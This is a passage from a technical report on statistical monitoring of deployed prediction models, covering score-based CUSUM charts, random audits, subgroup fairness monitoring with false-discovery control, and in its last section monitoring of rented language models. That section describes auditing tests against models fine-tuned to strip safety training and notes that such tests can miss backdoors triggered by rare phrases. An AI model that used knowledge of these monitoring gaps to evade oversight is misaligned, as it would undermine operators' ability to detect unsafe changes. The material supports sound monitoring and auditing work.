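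The share of patients whom doctors treat can vary under either assumption. If doctors also rely on recorded factors such as age, the monitor can compare patients of the same age and predicted risk, but it cannot adjust for doctors' unrecorded impressions.

### A CUSUM with a moving threshold

An ordinary CUSUM needs a known baseline and a specified change. Feng and colleagues estimate the baseline and leave the size and direction of the change open. In the logistic version of their score-based CUSUM, the statistic is

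$$C(t) = \max_{t' \le t} \Big\| \sum_{i=t'}^{t} (Y_i - \hat p_i)\, Z_i \Big\|_1.$$

The sum runs over untreated patients. $Y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ has the event, and $\hat p_i$ is the probability of that event, estimated only from earlier patients. $Z_i$ is a list of numbers such as 1 and the predicted risk, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the totals. If $\hat p_i$ is 0.3, the first total rises by 0.7 if the event occurs and falls by 0.3 if it does not. These changes cancel on average until calibration changes. The "score" in the name is $(Y_i - \hat p_i) Z_i$, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the size of the calibration change.

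The threshold, or dynamic control limit, moves as data arrive. At each step, the method simulates many sets of outcomes for the patients seen so far, assuming nothing has changed, and calculates the chart for each. It then sets the threshold so that the probability of a false alarm rises steadily to the permitted level over a fixed monitoring period. Because the simulations use the predicted risks of the patients who actually went untreated, the threshold adjusts when doctors start treating different people. It also allows for error in the estimated baseline, but when the initial sample was small, false alarms were still more common than intended.

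### How trust and retraining delay an alarm

Feng and colleagues tested the chart in simulations with a PFA limit of 10%. In one simulation, doctors began to follow the model more closely partway through. A CUSUM of the overall misclassification rate raised far too many false alarms, while the score-based CUSUM stayed within the 10% limit.

Another simulation varied how closely doctors followed a model whose calibration worsened most for patients with the highest predicted risks. With low trust, doctors treated about half of all patients, whatever the prediction. With high trust, they treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost nobody below it. Under the formula for high trust, only about one in 160 patients with a predicted risk of 70% goes untreated. The monitor would need about 16,000 such patients to collect useful outcomes from 100 untreated ones, but only about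 200 under low trust.

Detection took much longer as doctors' trust in the model increased. Under high trust, an alternative CUSUM that gave more weight to the few untreated high-risk patients never detected the change, even though it used the exact treatment probabilities. Trust made little difference when calibration also worsened for low-risk patients, whom doctors rarely treat.

Retraining can also delay an alarm, sometimes because it repairs the model. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, an earlier version of the paper, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) report that retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations after a large change, because the model took longer to recover than the monitor took to detect the fault. After a smaller change, retraining often repaired the model before the monitor detected the fault, and fewer than half of the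 runs raised an alarm.

Frequent retraining can also cause false alarms. In the 2024 simulations where the data did not change, the alarm rate matched the 10% target when the chart measured changes in the risk itself. When the chart used log-odds, which exaggerate small errors near 0% and 100%, the rate was higher but never above 20%. In the earlier version, the rates on these two scales were 19% and 24% for one type of model, so a hospital should simulate its own retraining process before relying on the 10% rate.

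### Nausea after surgery during the pandemic

Feng and colleagues also applied the chart to past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from January 2018 to May 2019. Patients counted as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The first 200 patients in the monitoring data supplied the baseline, monitoring began in mid-December 2019, and the PFA limit was 20%.

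The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. According to the 2022 version, its statistic had begun to climb in May, so the delay was about half a year if calibration changed then. The authors suggest three possible causes: a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, the virus's effects on patients' health, and a new departmental policy on anti-nausea drugs.

The new policy makes the alarm hard to interpret. If the policy changed which patients received extra drugs, it may have broken the conditional exchangeability assumption, and the alarm could reflect a change in doctors' choices rather than in the model's calibration.

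A second model, retrained after every ten observations, triggered no alarm. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient who will be ill above one who will not, rose from 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. But this model was monitored only from October 2020, months after the apparent change, so the absence of an alarm does not show that retraining would have prevented the first alarm.

### Which quantity to monitor, and with which data

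*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to monitor a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor either books a follow-up appointment for five days later or discharges the patient without one. The model predicts the risk under each option.

The monitor can use ordinary records, in which doctors choose treatments freely, or data from patients whose treatment was partly random. It can check the model's precision and negative predictive value (the share of its negative predictions that are right), either on average or within chosen subgroups. It can also check whether predicted risks are over-confident, meaning too close to 0% or 100%, in any subgroup.

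| Quantity | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with randomised treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Every patient could receive either treatment, and doctors have no unrecorded reasons for their choices | Every patient could receive either treatment |
| Predictive values by subgroup | Same as above | Same as above |
| Over-confident predictions | Doctors have no unrecorded reasons for their choices | None |

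The first two methods weight each patient by the inverse of their probability of receiving the treatment they got. A patient who went without an appointment, and had a 20% chance of doing so, counts five times. With ordinary records, the hospital must first run a study to estimate these probabilities. The third method needs no weights or preliminary study, but its results are harder to explain, and an alarm may mean only that the model was over-confident from the start.

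In the simulations, outcomes changed after 500 patients, and each method's probability of a false alarm was limited to 10% over 4,000 patients. The 12 settings differed in the size of the change, which patients it affected, and whether it concerned outcomes with or without an appointment. A naive monitor that ignored doctors' choices was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected all patients, but only because the model's apparent precision had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In other settings, this monitor was among the slowest.

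Of the methods that adjusted for treatment, checking for over-confidence consistently detected changes best, especially small changes or ones that affected few patients. Assigning treatment at random helped when outcomes changed for patients with an appointment, because the ordinary records contained few such patients. But it slowed detection when outcomes changed for patients without an appointment, because it left fewer patients in that group.

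Feng and colleagues conclude that using ordinary records to check this model for over-confidence is reasonable. However, real doctors often have unrecorded reasons for their decisions, and the simulated doctors had none.

### Random audits and withheld warnings

An audit avoids this assumption by making some decisions at random. If the lender accepts a random tenth of the applicants its model would reject, it makes 40 extra loans per 1,000 applications, of which about 19 are repaid. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 190 good applicants among the rejected, and so a true positive rate of 75%, with a standard error of about 3 points. A fall to 60% would be clear within the next 1,000 applications. The extra loans also lead to about 21 defaults on top of the usual 30, which lose the lender money and leave the borrowers with debts they cannot pay.

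Prati and de Faria simulated a system that received the outcomes of only a random 10% of the cases its model flagged. When each of these cases counted once, the estimated true positive rate was 43 points too low on average. Counting each one ten times cut the average error to 3 points, but the estimates still had a standard deviation of 14 points.

For the septic shock model, an audit would hide the warnings for a random tenth of patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out sets of this kind, whose members receive standard care whatever the model predicts. The ethical objection is that some of these patients will suffer harm that a warning would have prevented. The audit would withhold eight correct warnings per 1,000 patients and, if doctors did not spot the danger themselves, cause six more cases of septic shock. A fall in the model's true positive rate from 80%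 to 70% would cause 7.5 more cases per 1,000 patients. The audit would therefore continuously cause nearly as much harm as the fault it is meant to detect.

One reply is that nobody knows whether a new model's warnings help until someone tests them. *Just Trial Once* (2025) cites a failed trial of machine-learning support for diagnosing heart disease, and more successful ones for antibiotic prescribing. Warnings can also do harm, such as by encouraging antibiotic overuse. These are good reasons to run a randomised trial before launch, but weak reasons to keep withholding warnings already shown to save lives.

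A trial before launch can also show whether performativity is a problem at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions at random and compare the resulting outcomes. If the event rates with the two predictions are $p_0$ and $p_1$, their estimate of the number of people needed for each prediction, at the 5% significance level, is

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2(p_0+p_1) - (p_0+p_1)^2}{2(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

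The formula gives 80 patients per group if warnings cut the event rate from 10% to 2.5%, and about 6,600 if they cut it only to 9%. A trial of either size would detect the effect only about half the time, because the formula gives the sample size at which the expected difference just reaches significance. Doubling the number of patients raises the chance to about 80%.

Another reply is that the hospital can limit the audit to decisions where a mistake does little harm, such as follow-up appointments for patients near the cut-off. In their readmission simulations, Feng and colleagues also made patients more likely to receive the recommended treatment than the alternative. But auditing borderline patients provides little information about those at highest risk, for whom doctors' trust in the model is most likely to hide a fault.

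Existing differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace an audit. If similar applicants are assigned by chance to either a strict or a lenient loan officer, the lenient officer's extra loans show how some of the applicants the strict officer rejected would have behaved. This approach makes nobody's treatment worse, but it provides no information about applicants whom every officer rejects.

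Fairness audits raise a further ethical problem. To measure a small group's true positive rate as precisely as a large group's, the hospital would have to withhold warnings from a larger share of the small group. A lender's audit would have the opposite effect, giving loans to a larger share of the small group's rejected applicants.

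## Small subgroups and many monitors at once

A small group produces few outcomes, even if the hospital learns all of them the same day. Suppose a group supplies 5 of the 100 patients a day who need care, and the model's true positive rate for that group falls from 80% to 70%. The rate for the whole hospital falls only to 79.5%, which is too little to notice, so the group needs its own chart. With one false alarm every two years, that chart has an ARL of 3,650 cases. By the first-order rule, it detects the fall after

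$$\frac{\ln 3{,}650}{0.0282} \approx 291 \text{ cases},$$

or 58 days. The same fall across the whole population takes 4 days to detect.

Now suppose the hospital monitors 20 groups of this size. If each chart kept its two-year ARL, the hospital would get about ten false alarms a year. To bring the total back to one every two years, each chart needs an ARL of 40 years, or 73,000 cases, and the delay rises to 398 cases, or 80 days. The shortage of patients therefore adds 54 days to the delay, while the number of charts adds only 22. With 200 such groups the delay would still be only 96 days, because the number of charts enters through its logarithm. Halving the size of a group nearly doubles the delay. (Exact thresholds would shorten the 58 and 80 days to about 26 and 46, compared with 2.3 for the whole population.)

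The model misses about 29 extra patients from the small group in the 58 days before the slower chart detects the fall, fewer than the 40 it misses in the 4 days it takes to detect a fall across the whole population. But the harm is confined to one group, whose members face the higher risk for two months.

### Effective sample size

For a gap in true positive rates, the sample size that matters is the number of patients in the smaller group who need care, not the group's total size. Roy and colleagues use this number to work out the smallest gap that a single test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time:

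$$\text{smallest detectable gap} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n^+}}.$$

Here $n^+$ is the number of positive cases in the smallest group and $p$ is a typical rate, which they set at 30%. The table shows some results from their synthetic patient records, averaged over 16 diseases. Each gap is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Attribute | Positive cases in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Largest gap measured | Diseases with a significant gap |
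|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 149 | 15 points | 3 points | 0 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 33 points | 11 points | 0 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 60 points | 27 points | 11 of 16 |
| Area deprivation | 7 | 67 points | 54 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 3 | 102 points | 70 points | Not tested |

The 11-point gap for age was never significant, but this is weak evidence of fairness because the test would usually have missed even a 20-point gap. For race and insurance combined, the formula gives a detectable gap of over 100 points, which is impossible, so no disparity would have been large enough. The formula is only a rough guide, since the gap for area deprivation was significant for every disease despite being below its detectable size. This is probably because the largest gap need not involve the smallest group. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the detectable gap next to the measured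 one, which is easy to do and prevents the worst misunderstandings.

In the hospital, a group with 5 cases a day has about 150 a month. With true positive rates of about 80%, a monthly comparison of two such groups can reliably find a gap of 13 percentage points. To find a gap of 5 points, the hospital would need about 1,000 cases from each group, which would take 200 days to collect.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate similar limits for selection rates. If a model rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. Their test uses a normal approximation when there are at least 30 selections and 30 rejections both inside and outside the group. Otherwise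 it uses a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely.

This test gives small groups error margins that reflect their uncertainty more accurately, but it doesn't use evidence from other groups. It starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which pulls a small group's estimated rate slightly towards 50% rather than towards the rate for similar people. It is also designed for a single audit, so a hospital that repeated it every month would have the same problem as the engineer with the daily significance test.

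### Borrowing evidence from other groups

The simplest way to get more evidence is to merge related groups. If four groups with 5 cases a day each share a chart with a two-year ARL, a fall to 70% in all four takes 17 days to detect instead of 58. But if only one group gets worse, the merged rate falls only to 77.5%. Even a chart designed for that fall would take about 250 days to detect it, over four times as long as the affected group's own chart. Merging therefore makes sense when a likely fault would affect all the groups, such as a translation error for every patient who doesn't speak English.

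Many audits merge groups for convenience. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), analysts tend to drop groups that are too small or combine them into a category such as "other", whose members may have little in common. This affects intersectional subgroups most, because groups shrink quickly when they are defined by a combination of attributes such as race and sex. The paper proposes a regression that shares information between groups. It gave reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations and was considerably more accurate than analysing each group separately. If the regression assumes that the effects of the attributes add up, it can still miss a problem that affects only one combination of them.

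Shrinkage is a gentler form of merging. It moves each group's estimate part of the way towards the overall average, and moves small groups furthest. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable a model's explanations are across intersectional subgroups, uses a simple version:

$$\tilde{p}_g = w_g\,\hat{p}_g + (1-w_g)\,\bar{p}, \qquad w_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g+\lambda}.$$

Here $\hat p_g$ is the group's own estimate from $n_g$ cases, $\bar p$ is the average and $\lambda$ sets the amount of shrinkage. The best $\lambda$ is the variance of a single case divided by the variance of the true rates between groups. If a hospital's groups typically have true positive rates about 4 points from the average of 80%, the best $\lambda$ is $0.16/0.04^2 = 100$. A group with 30 cases and a measured rate of 60% then gets an estimate of 75%.

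Across many groups of this size, shrinkage would cut the typical error from 7.3 points to 3.5. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) provides similar evidence from simulated clinical trials, where the aim is to estimate how well a treatment works in each subgroup of patients. Every shrinkage method had a lower overall error than the standard estimates, and no method was clearly best.

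Overall error is the wrong measure for a fairness monitor, though. If the true rate in that group of 30 is 60%, shrinkage increases the typical error from 9 points to 15. Shrinkage most distorts the estimates for groups unlike the rest, which are the groups the monitor is supposed to find. A dashboard can reasonably show shrunken estimates to stop people overreacting to noise, but the alarm should use each group's own cases.

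Shrinkage works better inside a detector that only has to tell whether any stream has changed. Such a detector must estimate how far each stream has shifted, and poor estimates delay detection. Halme and Koivunen describe a CUSUM that estimates these shifts with the James–Stein estimator, a shrinkage formula. With normally distributed data, this can reduce the delay whatever the pattern of shifts, and it helps most when many streams shift slightly.

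### More labels or a wider tolerance

When labels are scarce but patients are not, the hospital can have clinicians assess more patients from small groups, and can also use the results to choose whom to assess next. Halme and Koivunen describe a scanning rule, proposed by Dragalin in 1996, that samples one stream until its CUSUM returns to zero or raises an alarm. If the CUSUM returns to zero, the rule moves to the next stream. An unchanged group would take about 5 assessments per visit. By a rough calculation for 20 groups, one of which has fallen to 70%, the rule needs about 1,100 assessments in total, compared with about 8,000 if the clinicians divide their time equally.

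This saves clinicians' time, but more than 300 cases must still come from the changed group, which takes over two months at 5 a day. If every case in that group is already labelled, extra assessments do not help.

The remaining option is to look only for larger changes. In a group with 5 cases a day, a chart designed for a fall to 60% would detect one after 78 cases, or 16 days. But it would take more than a year, on average, to detect a fall to 75%.

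Some fairness definitions allow larger gaps for smaller groups. Ferrara and colleagues discuss one that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population before comparing it with a limit. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up half the population may have a gap of 2 percentage points, and a group that makes up 2% may have a gap of 50 points. They quote the objection that this may leave a small group unprotected even when it is treated very unfairly. A hospital that can detect only large gaps in a small group should say so and keep the same standard for an acceptable gap.

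### One alarm for all the groups

If a software fault affects every group at once, waiting for any single group's chart wastes most of the evidence. A global alarm combines the charts. In 2010 Yajun Mei proposed adding up the CUSUMs of all $K$ streams and raising an alarm when the total reaches a threshold:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_t^{(k)} \ge b.$$

Each stream can have its own running total. Halme and Koivunen note that the method also works well when the change reaches different streams at different times.

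The sum is less suitable when only one or two groups change, because random fluctuations in the others add up too. Xie and Siegmund's 2013 method reduces this noise by assuming that each stream has only a probability $p$ of being affected. If $\ell_k$ is the log-likelihood ratio for a change in stream $k$ since some past time, the method adds up

$$\log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{\ell_k}\big)$$

over all the streams, and searches for the past time that gives the largest total. Suppose 19 unchanged groups each have $\ell_k = 1$ by chance, and one changed group has $\ell_k = 8$. In a plain sum, the noise outweighs the real evidence by 19 to 8. With $p = 0.1$, the 19 groups contribute 3.0 in total and the changed group contributes 5.7.

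Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated streams, varying the number that changed from 1 to 100 while holding the total information about the change constant. Xie and Siegmund's method was among the fastest to detect the change when very few streams were affected, but it lost its advantage as more were. The James–Stein CUSUM improved as more streams changed. A hospital that doesn't know whether a fault will affect few streams or many could run one method of each type, with stricter thresholds to offset the extra false alarms from running two.

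A global alarm shows that something has changed but not for which patients. That may be enough for the hospital to start checking for a broken data feed, but not to decide which patients need a second look or to tell a regulator which group the model has failed.

### Reporting which groups have changed

When a monitor flags groups as changed, a natural measure of error is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged groups that have not changed. If the monitor flags no groups, this share counts as zero.

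The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to limit the FDR in a single audit of a fixed dataset. It sorts the groups by strength of evidence and requires less evidence to flag each one when many have strong evidence. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, use it to test which groups have a disparity above a stated tolerance. Their audit of COMPAS, a US dataset used to study predictions of reoffending, flagged African-American men under 25 for a higher rate of positive predictions. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tested a similar approach in simulations. In one setting, false flags made up an average of 3.1% of the flagged groups with the new test and 0.8% with an ordinary t-test, both below 5%.

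Continuous monitoring is harder. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) shows that any monitor with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR of 1. Suppose no group ever changes. A monitor with a finite ARL is still certain to flag a group eventually. If a user waits for that first report, every group in it is a false discovery, so the FDR is 1. A longer ARL delays the report but doesn't make it more accurate.

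People act when a report appears, not on a date chosen in advance, so limiting the FDR at each fixed time doesn't solve the problem. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested a 2013 method by Gandy and Lau, which keeps the FDR at 5% at any fixed time, on 100 simulated streams that never changed. In 91% of the runs, the method made at least one false report within 400 observations.

Their solution is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. They call the new measure error over patience, or EOP:

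$$\text{EOP} = \sup \frac{\text{FDR}(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}.$$

The supremum is taken over every pattern of changes and every reporting rule $\tau$ with a finite expected time. If the EOP is at most $\alpha$ and the expected reporting time is at most $B$ observations, the report has an FDR of at most $\alpha B$. The user can wait for the first named group, for the fifth or for the end of the budget. An EOP of $\alpha$ also guarantees an ARL of at least $1/\alpha$.

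To meet this limit, the monitor runs an e-detector for each of the $K$ groups and sorts their values from largest to smallest, $M^{[1]} \ge M^{[2]} \ge \cdots \ge M^{[K]}$. It then finds the largest $r$ for which

$$M^{[r]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha r},$$

and names the top $r$ groups.

Suppose the hospital has 20 groups with 5 cases a day each, and wants an FDR of at most 10% in any report within a year. A year brings 1,825 cases per group, so $\alpha = 0.1/1{,}825$ and the threshold for naming $r$ groups is $365{,}000/r$. One day the four largest values are 210,000, 150,000, 130,000 and 4,000. No group reaches the 365,000 needed to be named alone, and the top two don't both reach 182,500. But the top three all exceed 121,667, so the hospital names those three.

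The proof bounds each group's contribution to the FDR. If a report lists $N$ groups, each has an e-detector value of at least $K/(\alpha N)$, so $1/N$ is at most $\alpha/K$ times that value. Each unchanged group on the list adds $1/N$ to the false share. An unchanged group's expected e-detector value is at most the expected monitoring time, so summing over all $K$ groups gives an FDR of at most $\alpha$ times the expected monitoring time.

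Under the first-order rule, the hospital would name a single changed group after about 91 days. If all 20 groups changed together, the lower threshold would cut the delay to about 70 days, which is still far slower than a global alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that some of this extra delay is unavoidable. Evidence that 19 groups have changed does not show that the twentieth has, so each group needs its own evidence. The 20 charts with a combined two-year ARL would take 80 days rather than 91, but they correspond to $\alpha = 1/3{,}650$, which allows an FDR of 50% for a report expected within a year.

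In another simulation, Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured how long it took to identify 80% of the changed streams at the same time. They compared their ranking method with a strict threshold of $K/\alpha$ for every stream, and with 100 separate charts that did not correct for the number of streams.

| Method | Chance of a false report in 400 observations without a change | Delay when 10 of 100 streams change | Delay when 50 change |
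|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 3% | 85 observations | 77 observations |
| Single strict threshold | 3% | 104 observations | 112 observations |
| Separate charts, unadjusted | 97% | 61 observations | 68 observations |

Ranking was clearly better than the strict threshold here, but the strict threshold has a stronger guarantee because it limits the expected number of false reports, not just their share.

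The guarantee has two conditions that a hospital could easily break. First, it covers only the groups that the monitor flags at the time of the report, not every group it has ever flagged. Second, each e-detector must stay valid given the past data from all the groups. This second condition allows groups to overlap and their outcomes to be correlated on the same day. But it fails if a faulty scanner affects one clinic's patients on Monday and another's on Tuesday, because the first group's misses then help to predict the second's.

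A hospital that wants an ordinary FDR limit of 10%, however long it monitors, can use e-processes instead of e-detectors. With the earlier weights $1/(s(s+1))$, if a single group changes after two years, the hospital would take about 154 days to identify it, compared with 91 using e-detectors.

### Groups that nobody thought to monitor

All of these methods need a list of groups, and the model may fail for a group that isn't on the list. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) gives an example from US census data. A model predicts incomes, and pay then rises among women under 36 who work in the private sector. Accuracy for these women drops sharply, but they make up only about 10% of the population, so overall accuracy barely changes.

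DriftInspector lists every combination of attributes that is common enough in the training data. As labels arrive, it compares each combination's performance in the current window with a reference window. The results are easy to interpret because each subgroup has a plain description, but the minimum size excludes rare groups. DriftInspector also reports drift in the whole dataset if any subgroup crosses the threshold. With 1,000 independent subgroups and a threshold of three standard errors, there would be a 93% chance of a false alarm in each window. Real subgroups overlap, which lowers that figure, but the threshold still needs to account for the number of subgroups tested.

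*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) handles features such as age without first dividing them into bands. In simulations, FairTree and the older tool SliceLine both had satisfactory false-positive rates, but FairTree was better at finding real differences. Medical images are harder to search because the patient's record may not include the relevant feature. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that automated searches exposed performance gaps in both synthetic and real images, and uses the recorded data to describe the subgroups found.

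Searching for a subgroup and testing it on the same cases would produce false discoveries, because among many subgroups some will look bad by chance. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore use one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the other to test it. The user chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance, and the test checks whether performance has fallen by more than the tolerance in any subgroup of at least that size. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from before the change and 8,000 from after it, the test detected a change in outcomes within a subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the better of two general-purpose tests.

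They also studied a readmission model that was moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but in one subgroup it fell by 15.4%. The test pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. The result is useful, but the subgroup made up 42% of the patients and there were about 7,000 records from each hospital, so the example shows little about how well the method finds problems in groups of 1% or 2%.

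*E-FairDrift* combines subgroup discovery with continuous monitoring. It looks for candidate subgroups in signals such as the model's confidence, errors and internal representations, so it doesn't need data on race or sex. It then runs an e-process for each subgroup and ranks the results to limit the false discovery rate. If labels are scarce, it samples cases for audit and weights them by their probability of selection.

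In simulated streams, E-FairDrift detected 53% of medium-sized harmful shifts and 77% of large ones. It did much better than a monitor of overall performance and nearly as well as one given the hidden groups. Because it missed nearly half of the medium-sized shifts, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that every subgroup is safe. None of the 30 streams without a shift caused an alarm, but a method with a 9% false-alarm rate would also raise no alarms in 30 such streams about 6% of the time. The paper describes these 30 runs as only a sanity check.

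### Missing or inferred group membership

Even a group on the hospital's list can be hard to monitor if staff haven't recorded who belongs to it. Roy and colleagues warn that in real health records, sensitive attributes are often missing or badly coded. Some organisations infer these attributes instead, as Meta does when it estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

Wrong guesses about group membership make a change in the group's metric look smaller. Suppose the hospital assigns 5 cases a day to a group, but only 80% of them really belong to it. When the group's true positive rate falls from 80% to 70%, the measured rate falls to 72%, and detection takes 89 days instead of 58. If only half of the patients belong to the group, detection takes 222 days. The delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the share of correct assignments, so improving the records can shorten the delay for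 a small group more than improving the detector.

Missing records can also bias the rate. Suppose staff record the language of 90% of the patients whom the model flags, because those patients get a longer interview, but only 60% of those it misses. For a group whose real true positive rate is 80%, the rate measured from the recorded cases is 86%. If staff then start recording the language of 90% of all patients, the measured rate drops by 6 points and may cause an alarm, although the model is no worse.

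Inferred membership can be wrong in a similar way. Surnames and postal areas identify some members of a group more reliably than others, and members who live among people of the same background may have different health needs or go to different clinics than members who live elsewhere. The hospital can check this by asking a random sample of patients which group they belong to and comparing the true positive rates under the stated and inferred labels. It should also run a chart for patients whose group is unknown, since a model that depends on complete records may fail first for people whose records have gaps.

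## Monitoring the behaviour of language models

Suppose the hospital also runs an assistant that answers patients' questions using a language model rented from a provider, which can change the model without telling the hospital. The assistant writes free text, so the hospital has to turn each answer into a number before any chart can monitor it. The hospital may use a second language model, called a judge, to score the answers. If the scores fall, patients may be asking harder questions, the assistant may have got worse, or the judge may have started giving lower scores to answers of the same quality.

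### Turning answers into numbers

Refusals are the easiest behaviour to record, with a 1 if the assistant declines to answer and a 0 if it answers. A classifier scores the toxicity of each answer, meaning how rude or hateful it is, between 0 and 1. A judge grades the quality of the answer on criteria such as accuracy and clarity. Xie also suggests tracking hallucination rates, calibration and how often people correct the model.

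The hospital can measure bias with matched prompts. It sends the same question twice and changes only a detail that suggests the patient's group, such as a name. The differences between the two scores form the stream, and the betting test for two groups applies to it directly.

Matching can save a lot of data. Suppose the assistant refuses 10% of questions from each group. For two unrelated questions, one from each group, the difference in refusals has a variance of 0.18. If only 4% of matched pairs contain exactly one refusal, the variance is 0.04, and the hospital needs less than a quarter as many pairs to find a gap of a given size. But matched prompts measure only the effect of the detail that differs within a pair. Real patients from two groups may also differ in dialect or in what they ask, so live traffic can contain a gap that matched prompts miss.

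### Live traffic and fixed test prompts

Live traffic shows how the assistant treats real patients, but a change in the patients can look like a change in the model. For example, the refusal rate will rise if more people ask for something the assistant should refuse. Successive exchanges also depend on each other, as Xie points out, because users adapt to earlier answers. If the assistant wrongly refuses a question and the patient rephrases it three times, one fault can produce four refusals. Scoring whole conversations instead of single messages reduces this problem.

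The alternative is to send the same test prompts repeatedly. Because the prompts don't change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the model, the software around it or the judge. However, this method misses faults that the prompts don't trigger. For example, a set of single questions would never trigger a bug that Anthropic introduced in its coding tool, Claude Code, in March 2026, because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

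The hospital therefore needs both sources. Fixed prompts help it tell a change in the model from a change in the patients, and live traffic covers situations that nobody thought to put in the test set.

### Testing for a shift larger than a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare a current model with a baseline version by betting. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function gives the answers scores $b_t$ (baseline) and $b'_t$ (current) between 0 and 1. The bettor's wealth then becomes

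$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\phi_{t-1}$ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier prompts which scores have become more or less common. The bettor can therefore win even if the average score stays the same, for example if most answers become slightly more polite and a few become extremely toxic.

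Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two models as the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any allowed network can achieve. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1 + \varepsilon$, which is never more than $e^\varepsilon$. The bettor then cannot expect to gain, so the usual threshold of 20 limits the PFA to 5%.

In their first experiment, they fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during the process. With the tolerance for change set to zero, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. It needed only hundreds of prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When nothing had changed, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. With only 24 runs per model, that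 means at most one false alarm for each, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the experiment is.

The tolerance is hard to choose because the distance has no everyday meaning. Richter and colleagues suggest setting it to the distance produced by a change that the operator would accept. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings, which control the randomness of its answers, gave a distance of 0.0038. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on unrelated tasks had made it more toxic, and the test still detected all five fine-tuned versions with this tolerance. One of these, trained partly on describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An operator should therefore test behaviours that an update was never meant to affect.

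For translation, the tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompt. The test then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and detected a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

Like the betting test for fairness, this test suits an audit after each update better than a monitor that runs for years. The tolerance makes late changes even harder to detect, because dividing by $e^{0.0038}$ at each of 1,000 prompts cuts the wealth by a factor of 45. The auditor also needs the baseline model or its stored answers. Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that a rare phrase activates.

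### Detecting changes behind an API

A hospital that rents a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to the provider's software, may not know that the model has been updated and that the update needs auditing. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitor such a model by sending it the letter "x" and requesting one token (a word or part of a word).

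Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. Most changes to a model affect all its weights, so these numbers shift even when the prompt has nothing to do with the change. They also vary slightly between identical requests, because the provider processes requests in batches and on different machines. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several responses and computes

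$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{before}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}}\right|,$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average for token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. A permutation test shows how large $S$ would be by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It told changed models from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for repeating 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for comparing longer pieces of generated text. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly sampling costs \$0.14 a year with log probabilities, \$332 with the algebra questions and \$146 with the longer texts. The log-probability method samples one response an hour, and each test used ten responses from before a possible change and ten from after it, so the hospital would wait about ten hours to collect enough new ones.

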